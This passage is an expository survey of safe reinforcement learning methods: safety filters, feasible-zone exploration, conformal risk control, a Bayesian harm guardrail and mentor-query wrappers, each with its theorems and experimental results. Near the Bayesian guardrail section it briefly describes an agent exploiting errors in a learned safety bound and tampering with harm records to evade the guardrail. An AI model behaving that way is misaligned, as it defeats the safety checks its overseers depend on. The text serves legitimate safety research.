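*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) assumes that the constraint is known but the effects of actions are not. For each state and action, the agent starts with a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. It may take an action only if every possible next state is safe and has a permitted action. The permitted state-action pairs form the *feasible zone*, a controlled-invariant set that also specifies which actions are permitted.

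The agent tries every action in the zone and records where each one leads. It then uses a slope limit L on the dynamics to learn about actions outside the zone. If L = 2 and an action takes the agent from x to y, the same action taken from a state one unit away from x must lead to somewhere within two units of y, so the agent can rule out any outcome farther away. With fewer possible outcomes left, more actions pass the test and the zone grows, which lets the agent collect more data. The process ends when neither the zone nor the model changes, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

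They prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model never becomes less certain, and that exploration reaches the equilibrium in finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions. The zone may still be smaller than with perfect knowledge. Computing everything the slope limit implies is intractable in general, so their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that can fail to rule out some possibilities that the slope limit excludes.

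None of the simulated experiments violated a constraint. The algorithm found all of the largest possible zone for an object that the agent pushes along a line, 96% of it for a simple vehicle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% of it for a pendulum.

These results depend heavily on the information the agent starts with. In the first task, the true slope limit was 1.73. The agent found the whole zone with L = 1.9, but only about 1% of it with L = 2. Similarly, it found the whole zone if it started with the true dynamics within two units of the resting state, but less than 1% if it started with them only within one unit.

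A high value of L is therefore safe but can stop exploration almost immediately. Yang and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering L until the agent makes progress, without going below the true limit. An engineer who doesn't know the true limit has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

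## Does a learner trained behind a filter perform worse?

Engineers often train a controller without a safety filter and add the filter afterwards, which can worsen the controller's performance. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, simulated a small quadrotor flying a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A controller trained without a filter scored 222 out of 250 when flown without one, but 200 with the filter on, because it had never learned to allow for the filter's corrections. Such a controller may also keep pushing against a limit while the filter pushes it back, causing a jerky motion that engineers call *chattering*.

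The obvious remedy is to train the controller with the filter running, but the overrides could mislead it because it never observes what its unsafe actions would have done. It may also come to rely on the filter to correct its mistakes.

### The perfect-filter theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, the overrides cost nothing in the long run. In their proof, an action is safe in a state s if it cannot take the system out of the largest controlled-invariant safe set. In symbols, a perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a into an action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions:

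- φ(s, a) is always safe.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The *filtered environment* is the original system with the filter built in. When the learner proposes a, it receives the reward and the next state that φ(s, a) produces, and it doesn't need to know that a filter exists. The theorem makes three claims about learning there:

- **Safety.** If training starts inside the safe set, the system never leaves it, whatever the learner proposes.
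- **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process with fixed rules and bounded, discounted rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best possible total reward in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter on the real system comes within ε of the best policy that never fails.

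Safety follows from the first condition on φ. If the filter doesn't change, the filtered environment is itself a decision process with fixed rules, so the algorithm converges there as long as its other requirements, such as trying every action often enough, are also met.

To prove optimality, let V(s) be the best total reward obtainable from state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. In the filtered environment,

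V(s) = max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]},

where r is the reward and s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). On the real system, if we allow only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]}.

As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through only safe ones, by the first condition, and all of them, by the second. Both maxima are therefore over the same set, and the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best total reward is the same in both cases. The learner's policy also earns the same reward in both, since the filter makes the system take the same actions, so its shortfall from the best is the same too.

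The proof doesn't depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. A filter that brakes hard and one that steers gently away lead to the same optimum, but the learner may find it sooner with one than with the other. Unlike the regret bounds for problems without states, the theorem covers only what happens in the limit, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning as an open question.

### When the filter is not perfect

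The theorem assumes a perfect filter. To build one, an engineer has to know which states count as failures and where every action could lead. When the constraint is unknown, as in GoOSE, the filter has to learn it and blocks many safe actions in the meantime. The filter also changes as it learns, so the filtered environment no longer has the fixed rules that the convergence claim requires.

The same proof shows how much a fixed but overcautious filter reduces performance. The best achievable policy in the filtered environment is the best one that uses only actions the filter can let through, so the loss is whatever the blocked safe actions would have added. That could be nothing, or nearly everything if the filter permits little more than standing still.

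*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that comes close to a direct test. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay within one unit of the centre, although the reward is highest two units away. The task is simple enough that the safe set can be calculated exactly. A standard learning algorithm trained through an exact filter scored −219.40, almost the same as the best safe controller's −219.37. With a filter that ignored the limit on acceleration, the same algorithm scored −241 at a cautious setting, and none of its runs stayed safe at a looser one.

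### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must drive to a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving fast along a circle, and must not cross the wall. The learner was soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and they ran each method five times with different random seeds.

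The team had no formula for the safe set, so they used the simulator to train a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter allows an action only if, in simulation, the fallback policy can then bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps without an accident.

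The experiments compared the filtered learners with unfiltered soft actor-critic, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected cost of violations. Over 100,000 steps of Goal and 150,000 of Circle, the rollout-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

Both filtered learners ended with scores at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. On Circle, the learner behind the rollout-based filter improved fastest and scored highest. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered learner crashes often when it tries to go fast near the wall, and that the filter prevents this wasted experience. The effect was weaker on Goal, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway. Constrained policy optimisation learned much more slowly. When the team ran it to convergence,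 it caught up on Goal but still scored below the best learner on Circle.

These experiments show that filtering need not hurt performance, but the comparison of learning speed makes the filters look better than they are. It leaves out the two million steps used to train the fallback policy, 13 to 20 times as many as the learner took. This extra training is easy to justify if one filter serves many tasks, but not if it serves only one. The team also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several on the same tasks and keeping the one with the best results.

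### Training with the filter or adding it later

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the training for their quadrotor in three ways. The filter corrected the learner's actions, the learner lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state the filter could certify. The table gives the finished controllers' average test scores out of 250 with the filter on and off.

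| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the best controller trained behind it scored 7% more than the one trained with neither filter nor penalty. But penalising violations during training, without a filter, achieved most of this gain. The remaining difference of about 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. On a real drone, the plain controller scored 264 out of 375, one trained with a violation penalty scored 312, and the best one trained behind the filter scored 316.

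The filter made a bigger difference during training. Violations fell from 83% of the simulated training steps to 0.2%, and a few remained because the team let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution. Learners with filtered actions and certified starting states also reached a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. The full method took five times as long to compute each step, so the filter probably lengthened training overall in a fast simulator. The saving in steps would matter more on a real machine, where each step takes time anyway and crashes are expensive.

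Some of the faster learning came from the starting states. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, warn that published comparisons often give the safe learner easier starts or better-tuned settings than the learners it is compared with. When they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested all their controllers from the same certified states, but the standard learners had not trained only on such states. Safe starts alone improved both learning speed and the final score.

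Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, changing only whether the learner trained through its filter. On a version of the Circle task, the average score was 19.2 with this training and 9.0 without it, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. Each condition had only three training runs, and the scores without this training varied widely.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) also found a benefit from training behind a filter. Its learner chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Without the filter and the penalty for triggering it, the average wait was shorter on all three tasks, falling from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on the most affected task. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered.

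### How projection blurs the learning signal

Suppose any acceleration up to 0.5 is safe, and a filter uses projection to replace each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe value. Proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.5, so they produce the same reward and the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

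Many learners improve their policy in small steps, estimating how a slight change in the action would affect the total reward. If the best acceleration is 0.2 and the learner proposes 0.8, a step to 0.7 changes nothing, because the filter replaces both with the same action. The learner therefore gets no sign that it should accelerate less. This is compatible with the perfect-filter theorem, because the optimum is still at 0.2 and a learner that keeps trying the whole range of actions will eventually find it. With several controls, projection removes only the effect of moving at right angles to the limit, so the learner can still find out whether to move along it.

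The effect depends on where the projection sits. If it is part of the environment, the learner is unmodified, and its *critic*, the component that estimates the long-run value of each action, has to learn from data that all actions above 0.5 have the same value. A learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, so the learner may still get a slight push in some direction. If the projection is the last layer of the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, and the learner calculates how a small change in its proposal would change the safe action. For a proposal of 0.8, that change is exactly zero.

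Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the projection is in the environment or in the policy. For one common type of learner, which picks actions at random and whose critic scores only states, the updates are also identical. The two arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which the team tested on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management system, with seven training runs each. Projection in the environment did clearly better on three of the four tasks and about equally well on the pendulum. Several runs with projection in the policy never converged.

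A penalty on corrections, as in the quadrotor experiments, restores the missing signal. If the penalty is the square of the correction, it is 0.09 for proposing 0.8 and 0.04 for proposing 0.7, which pushes the learner back towards the limit. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable score, because the learner can avoid it by proposing the safe action directly. In practice, though, heavy penalties made results on the pendulum much worse.

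Projection in the policy, with the better of two such remedies on each task, matched or beat projection in the environment with a penalty. But it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, and it requires rebuilding the learner around the filter, which loses the main advantage of a wrapper.

Switching to a fallback policy may interfere less than projection. In simulated spacecraft docking, Hamilton and colleagues got the best results from a filter that didn't intervene until the last moment, then switched to the fallback. They think this gave the learner more varied experience than filters that kept steering it away from the limits.

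### Learning the filter at the same time

When no good filter is available in advance, the filter and the learner have to improve together. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) does this with MASE, a wrapper for any reinforcement learning algorithm. Each action has an unknown safety cost, which must not exceed a known limit b. The filter estimates this cost as μ, with an error bound Γ, and permits an action only if μ + Γ ≤ b. If the system reaches a state with no permitted action, the filter triggers an emergency stop that returns it to its starting state.

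The learner then gets a penalty for the action that led there, before any violation has happened. The penalty is c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest error bound among the actions in the new state. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 if Γ is 0.5 and 20 if Γ is 0.05. Early in training, a stop may only reflect the filter's imprecise estimates, and a harsh penalty could teach the learner to avoid a good route. Once the estimates are precise, a stop means that a violation was close. As the error bounds shrink, MASE recalculates the penalties in the learner's stored data to match the current filter.

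Wachi and colleagues prove that their method is safe with high probability if the error bounds hold everywhere and the emergency stop works in every state. They report no safety violations in grid worlds or in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. The emergency stop is the more demanding assumption because an aircraft, unlike a factory robot, can't freeze until someone resets it.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) starts with some initial data and a definition of failure. It trains several neural networks to predict how the system moves, and treats the predictions as unreliable wherever the networks disagree. The filter trains entirely on simulated experience from these networks and learns to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. The filtered learner then collects real data, which improves the predictions, so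 the next filter can be less restrictive. The permitted region grows much as GoOSE's pessimistic set does, but without a proof that the real system stays safe.

The team tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole and on a two-legged walker. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods, and on the cart it failed at most once per training run. But a related learner with no safety mechanism consistently scored higher, though some of its lead may have come from unsafe behaviour. On the walker, the filtered learner's score soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suspect that the reliable region grows too slowly in systems with many variables. If so, the filter would be limiting the learner's performance.

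In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues also learn the filter, without a formal guarantee. Their largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of an area representing a person. While walking, the filtered robot stayed out in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80% for the unfiltered robot, and kept 97% of the unfiltered robot's score.

When the simulation pushed the robot, the success rate was 85% with FAITH and 22% without a filter. FAITH also lowered the score by about a third, because the robot often fell over, away from the person. A much simpler filter, added to the finished controller without retraining, also succeeded in about 85% of these trials and lowered the score by only 6%. Training through the filter therefore isn't always worth the extra work.

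### Playing against an opponent

A robot that competes with others can be safe and still lose to an opponent who finds a weakness in its play. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the perfect-filter theorem to two-player games in which a player who breaks a safety rule loses immediately. A policy's *exploitability* is the gap between the result that perfect play guarantees and the policy's result against the opponent best able to beat it.

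When both players train behind perfect filters, they may reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy. Wu and colleagues prove that the filtered policies are then also in equilibrium in the original game, provided both players stick to safe actions. A perfect filter leaves safe actions alone, so if switching to another safe policy helped a player in the original game, it would also have helped in training, and the training game would not have been in equilibrium. The result doesn't cover an opponent who risks an unsafe action that usually works.

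In a simulated game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots that trained and played behind the same learned filter won more often than robots trained with eight other safe learning methods, and had the lowest measured exploitability. That measurement used only the opponents in the tournament, so an opponent trained specifically to beat these robots might do better.

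### Removing the filter at deployment

The optimality claim applies only if the filter stays on after training. Training behind a perfect filter doesn't discourage unsafe proposals unless the learner is penalised for corrections. If the best safe acceleration is 0.5, proposing 1 gets the same reward as proposing 0.5, because the filter turns the 1 into 0.5. Without the filter, the same proposal would make the system accelerate at 1.

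The quadrotor controller trained with the smallest correction penalty scored 213 with the filter on and only 11 with it off. With a penalty of 10, the average score was the same either way, but scores varied much more without the filter. Every type of controller in that experiment broke the limits once the filter was off, including those that still scored well.

Hamilton and colleagues studied whether learners come to depend on the filter by training 880 of them on a pendulum task and two versions of spacecraft docking. In the two-dimensional version, one group trained behind a filter docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Adding a penalty for triggering the filter narrowed the gap to 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In the three-dimensional version, learners trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%).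 With identical settings, some random seeds produced learners that depended on the filter and others did not.

In a ranking of training methods by performance without the filter, unfiltered training with a penalty for violations came out best overall. Among the methods that kept training safe, a penalty for triggering the filter worked best. The ranking is useful to an engineer who trains in a simulator but can't run the filter on the finished machine, perhaps because its computer is too slow. That engineer should use a penalty, train with several random seeds and test each controller without the filter before deployment. Good results would be encouraging, but the filter's proof of safety would no longer apply.

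## Can a filter protect against systems that no smoothness model describes?

GoOSE and similar filters certify an untried option because it is close to options they have measured. This works for controller gains, which are numbers on a scale, but it fails for text, molecules and software commands, where a tiny change can make a safe option dangerous. Methanol has one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms fewer than ethanol, and a small glass of it can blind or kill. A stray space in a delete command can make it erase a whole disk instead of a folder.

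A distance between commands is easy to define, for example by counting the characters that differ, but it has no useful slope limit. Suppose a command has a safety margin of 1, and changing one character can reduce the margin to −1. The slope limit L must then be at least 2 per character, so the filter can certify only commands within half a character of the original, which leaves only the original itself. A neural network can supply a subtler distance, but someone would still have to show that the safety margin changes slowly with that distance.

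Other filters replace the distance with statistics on past cases, a list of competing theories about the world, or a person who can answer questions.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to give a probabilistic guarantee about the next one. Suppose an engineer has recorded the size of a model's error in 99 past cases, and a new case comes from the same source. If every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so with 90% probability it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. The method compares only the errors, not the cases themselves, so the cases can be texts or molecules.

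*Conformal risk control* applies the same idea to an average loss. Suppose a filter has an adjustable strictness, and the loss is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The engineer looks for the least strict setting at which

(harmful outputs in n past cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new case as harmful. With 99 past cases and α = 5%, a setting passes only if at most four of them were harmful. With fewer than 19 cases, no setting passes, even if none of the outputs was harmful. The standard proof also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss.

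A filter can break the guarantee by changing how the system behaves, because new cases then no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system's position must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that positive commands raise the position, but they lower it. During data collection, every command is negative, so the position rises and every run is safe. The filter then sets its safety margin from the recorded errors and gives positive commands when the position is near zero, which push it below zero. A larger margin makes these commands stronger. The remedy is to recalibrate repeatedly and limit how much the model error can grow with each update.

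### A limit on the fraction of unsafe trials

SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use to keep the fraction of unsafe trials below α, adapts to failures as they happen. It builds its safe set from a Gaussian process, as SafeOpt does, but adjusts the interval multiplier β after every trial, so it doesn't need a kernel norm bound. It keeps a running score Δ, which starts below 1 and changes after each trial by

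η(e − a),

where e is 1 for an unsafe trial and 0 for a safe one, η is a step size, and a is a target slightly below α. A higher score means a larger β. Once Δ reaches 1, β is infinite and only the seed set remains available.

Suppose a run has 100 trials, with α = 10%, η = 2 and Δ starting at 0. The formula for a gives about 0.086, so an unsafe trial adds 1.83 to the score and a safe one subtracts 0.17. If the first trial is unsafe, the algorithm has to make five trials from the seed set before it may try anything else.

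The safety proof uses only this arithmetic. An unsafe trial can happen only while the score is below 1, so the score never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). Over T trials, the number of unsafe ones is therefore at most

aT + (1 + η(1 − a) − Δ₁)/η,

where Δ₁ is the starting score. The algorithm sets a so that this equals αT. The kernel can therefore be completely wrong without affecting safety.

In simulations with a length scale three times too long and α = 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limit and reached 97.5% of the best possible score after 20 trials. SafeOpt reached 94.5% after 25 trials, by which point more than 30% of its trials had been unsafe.

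With noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm counts every unsafe trial as unsafe. For 25 trials, δ = 10% and normally distributed noise, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee for any α above zero, but the proof also requires a to be positive, since otherwise safe trials don't lower the score. With the example's settings, a is positive only in runs of more than 15 trials. In a run of nine, a single unsafe trial puts the unsafe share above 10%, and the algorithm doesn't rule that out. SAFE-BOCP also tends to use up its allowance of unsafe trials, because when the score is zero or below, β is zero and the algorithm certifies any option whose estimated q is not negative.

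### Staying close to a safe policy

Language models and molecule generators choose their outputs at random, with probabilities that an engineer can often compute. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities in place of a distance. The method starts from a safe policy, such as an earlier version of the model, with an expected loss of at most α. An optimiser produces a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. The filter caps the new policy's probability for each output at c times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

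The table shows a made-up example with three possible outputs, of which only C is harmful.

| Output | Safe policy | New policy | Capped, c = 2 | Capped, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| C (harmful) | 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

The filter makes C rare because the safe policy rarely produces C, so the filter doesn't have to recognise C as harmful. The new policy needs no retraining, since the filter can draw outputs from it and discard some. With c = 2, the filter keeps every A, 60% of the Bs and 4% of the Cs.

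To choose c, the filter reuses the safe policy's record. An output that is five times as likely under the capped policy as under the safe one counts five times. Suppose the record contains 1,000 outputs in exactly the safe policy's proportions. With c = 2, the ten Cs together weigh 50 out of 1,000. The filter then adds an imaginary harmful output with the largest weight, 5, which makes the estimated risk 55/1,005, or 5.5%. The estimate is 9.9% with c = 5 and 11.7% with c = 6, so for α = 10% the filter chooses a cap of about 5.

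The search tests caps in increasing order and stops at the first one that fails. Picking the largest cap that looked acceptable would instead favour caps whose risk the data happened to understate, which is the selection effect again.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is now the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap changes when one recorded case replaces another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the code approximates them and the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

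A limit on expected loss, like an expected budget of violations, permits individual failures, and these can cluster. If α = 10% and one question in ten is about drug doses, the system could answer all of those harmfully and everything else perfectly, and still meet the limit. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee suits decisions about whole populations better than decisions about a particular action.

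Their medical experiment tests a related method that deletes doubtful claims from answers, rather than the policy cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 health questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The loss is the fraction of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter filter can increase this loss. If one of four claims is false, deleting a true one raises the fraction from 25% to 33%. Standard conformal risk control doesn't cover such losses, so the team extended it.

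The team tested 20 limits, from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The false fraction stayed at or below the limit at every setting, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were false, by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those judgements.

The biomolecular experiment does test the policy cap, but on artificial functions that imitate molecular design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence counted as infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of adjacent symbols. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept this share under control, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer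 trials. A 60% failure rate is tolerable only when a failure does no harm beyond wasting a trial.

### A Bayesian guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes refusing any action whose probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail keeps a list of theories, each of which predicts observations and the probability that an action causes harm. It gives each theory a prior probability and updates that probability by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The main assumption is that the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior P(τ*) above zero.

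The derivation first shows that the data are unlikely to make the true theory look very implausible. Let D be the data so far and W = 1/P(τ*|D). When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by P(z|D)/P*(z|D), where P is the average prediction of all the theories and P* is the true theory's prediction. Since z really follows P*, the expected value of this factor is

Σ P*(z|D) · P(z|D)/P*(z|D) = Σ P(z|D) ≤ 1,

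summing over every z that the true theory allows. W therefore doesn't grow on average. Like a gambler's money in a fair game, it has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, P(τ*|D) never falls below δP(τ*).

Now let h(τ) be the probability, under theory τ, that the proposed action causes harm. Multiplying and dividing by P(τ*|D) gives

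h(τ*) = P(τ*|D)h(τ*) / P(τ*|D) ≤ max over τ of P(τ|D)h(τ) / (δP(τ*)).

The guardrail can compute the right-hand side without knowing which theory is true, provided it has a value for P(τ*).

This bound is often too loose to use. Suppose three theories have current probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the risk of harm under them is 1%, 1% and 20% respectively. With δ = 5% and P(τ*) = 10%, the bound is 0.009/0.005 = 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

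Bengio and colleagues therefore derive a tighter bound. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction s of the total for that theory and all likelier ones. If s is below δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set and the risk is at most the highest risk under any theory kept. With s = 0.004, all three theories stay and the bound is 20%.

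This bound holds simultaneously for every action at every time, so an optimiser can't invalidate it by making many proposals. But the risks of separate actions still add up over a run. The engineer also has to choose s without knowing P(τ*), which is much like guessing the kernel norm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated "exploding bandit" with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety.

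Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the guardrail refused almost every action when s was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. It refused few actions when s was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all the theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proof guarantees nothing once s exceeds about 0.001, so good results at higher values don't support the guarantee.

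The paper ends with six open problems:

- The guardrail may be far too cautious, because some theories that fit the data will treat harmless actions as harmful.
- The probabilities of the theories are hard to compute.
- The guardrail has to search for a cautious but plausible theory every time the agent proposes an action.
- A complete theory of the world is too large to work with, so the bounds may have to use partial explanations.
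- Someone has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a computable probability.
- A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them.

The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data until the recording fails, so until then data alone can't favour the right one. With a small enough s, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories, so it can still block a first attempt to tamper with the records if the right theory counts tampering as harm.

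### Asking for help

An agent can also avoid trying dangerous actions by asking a mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study such an agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent never observes how risky its actions are and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

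They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 groups, with two actions available, and the mentor's choice in one group reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks about only 1,000 groups has to guess in the other 9,000. In their construction, with L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

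The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use this assumption to build a wrapper for existing learners. When the learner proposes an action, the wrapper allows it if the mentor chose the same action when asked for help in an earlier situation within distance ε of the current one. Otherwise, the wrapper asks the mentor and follows the answer. It needs no seed set, because every situation is unfamiliar at the start and so it asks the mentor.

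The proof assumes *local generalisation*: applying advice from a situation a distance d away adds at most Ld to the risk. A mistaken proposal that passes the test therefore adds at most Lε. If the learner disagrees with the mentor R times, the total added risk is at most LεR. The wrapper sets ε according to the length of the run, so that both the total added risk and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor tend to zero as runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to systems where actions have irreversible effects, and prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

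The method still needs a distance, but this one measures how well advice about one situation applies to another, rather than how fast safety changes between actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading X-rays, who would usually treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot alike. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two spots must be far apart under this distance. The agent doesn't need to know L or have a full description of the distance, but it must be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. The 2024 paper shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if any departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes.

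The number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps need about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Useful descriptions of text typically have hundreds of dimensions, so the bound offers little reassurance for language models.

Experiments with language models use simpler methods without such proofs. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that telling agents they may quit a risky task substantially improved safety in tests of 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model hands tasks to a stronger one when it expects to fail, and the benefit depends on how accurately the weaker model predicts its own success. Both methods rely on the model's judgement, so neither is independent of the model as an outside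 filter would be.

### What each method has to trust

| Method | Guarantee | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-BOCP | The fraction of unsafe trials is at most α | The seed set and the detection of failures |
| Conformal Policy Control | The expected loss is at most α plus a small term | The safe policy, the record of its losses and a stable mix of inputs |
| Bayesian guardrail | With probability at least 1 − δ, no action's risk exceeds its computed bound | The list of theories, their priors and the calculation |
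| Asking a mentor | The risk added to the mentor's own tends to zero as runs get longer | The mentor, the measure of familiarity and the learner |

The mentor method is the only one of the four whose safety guarantee depends on how well the optimiser learns. GoOSE's guarantee, by contrast, holds even for a hostile optimiser. If the mentor method's learner keeps proposing the wrong action in familiar situations, R grows with the length of the run and the bound on added risk becomes useless.

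The right choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. The two conformal methods make the weakest assumptions and suit failures that do little harm and that people can detect, such as an infeasible molecule design. An agent that can delete a company's only backup needs a stricter safeguard. The Bayesian guardrail would require probabilities that are very hard to compute for such an agent. Asking a person before every irreversible action is simpler, but it works only if the filter can recognise those actions and the person has time to judge each one carefully.
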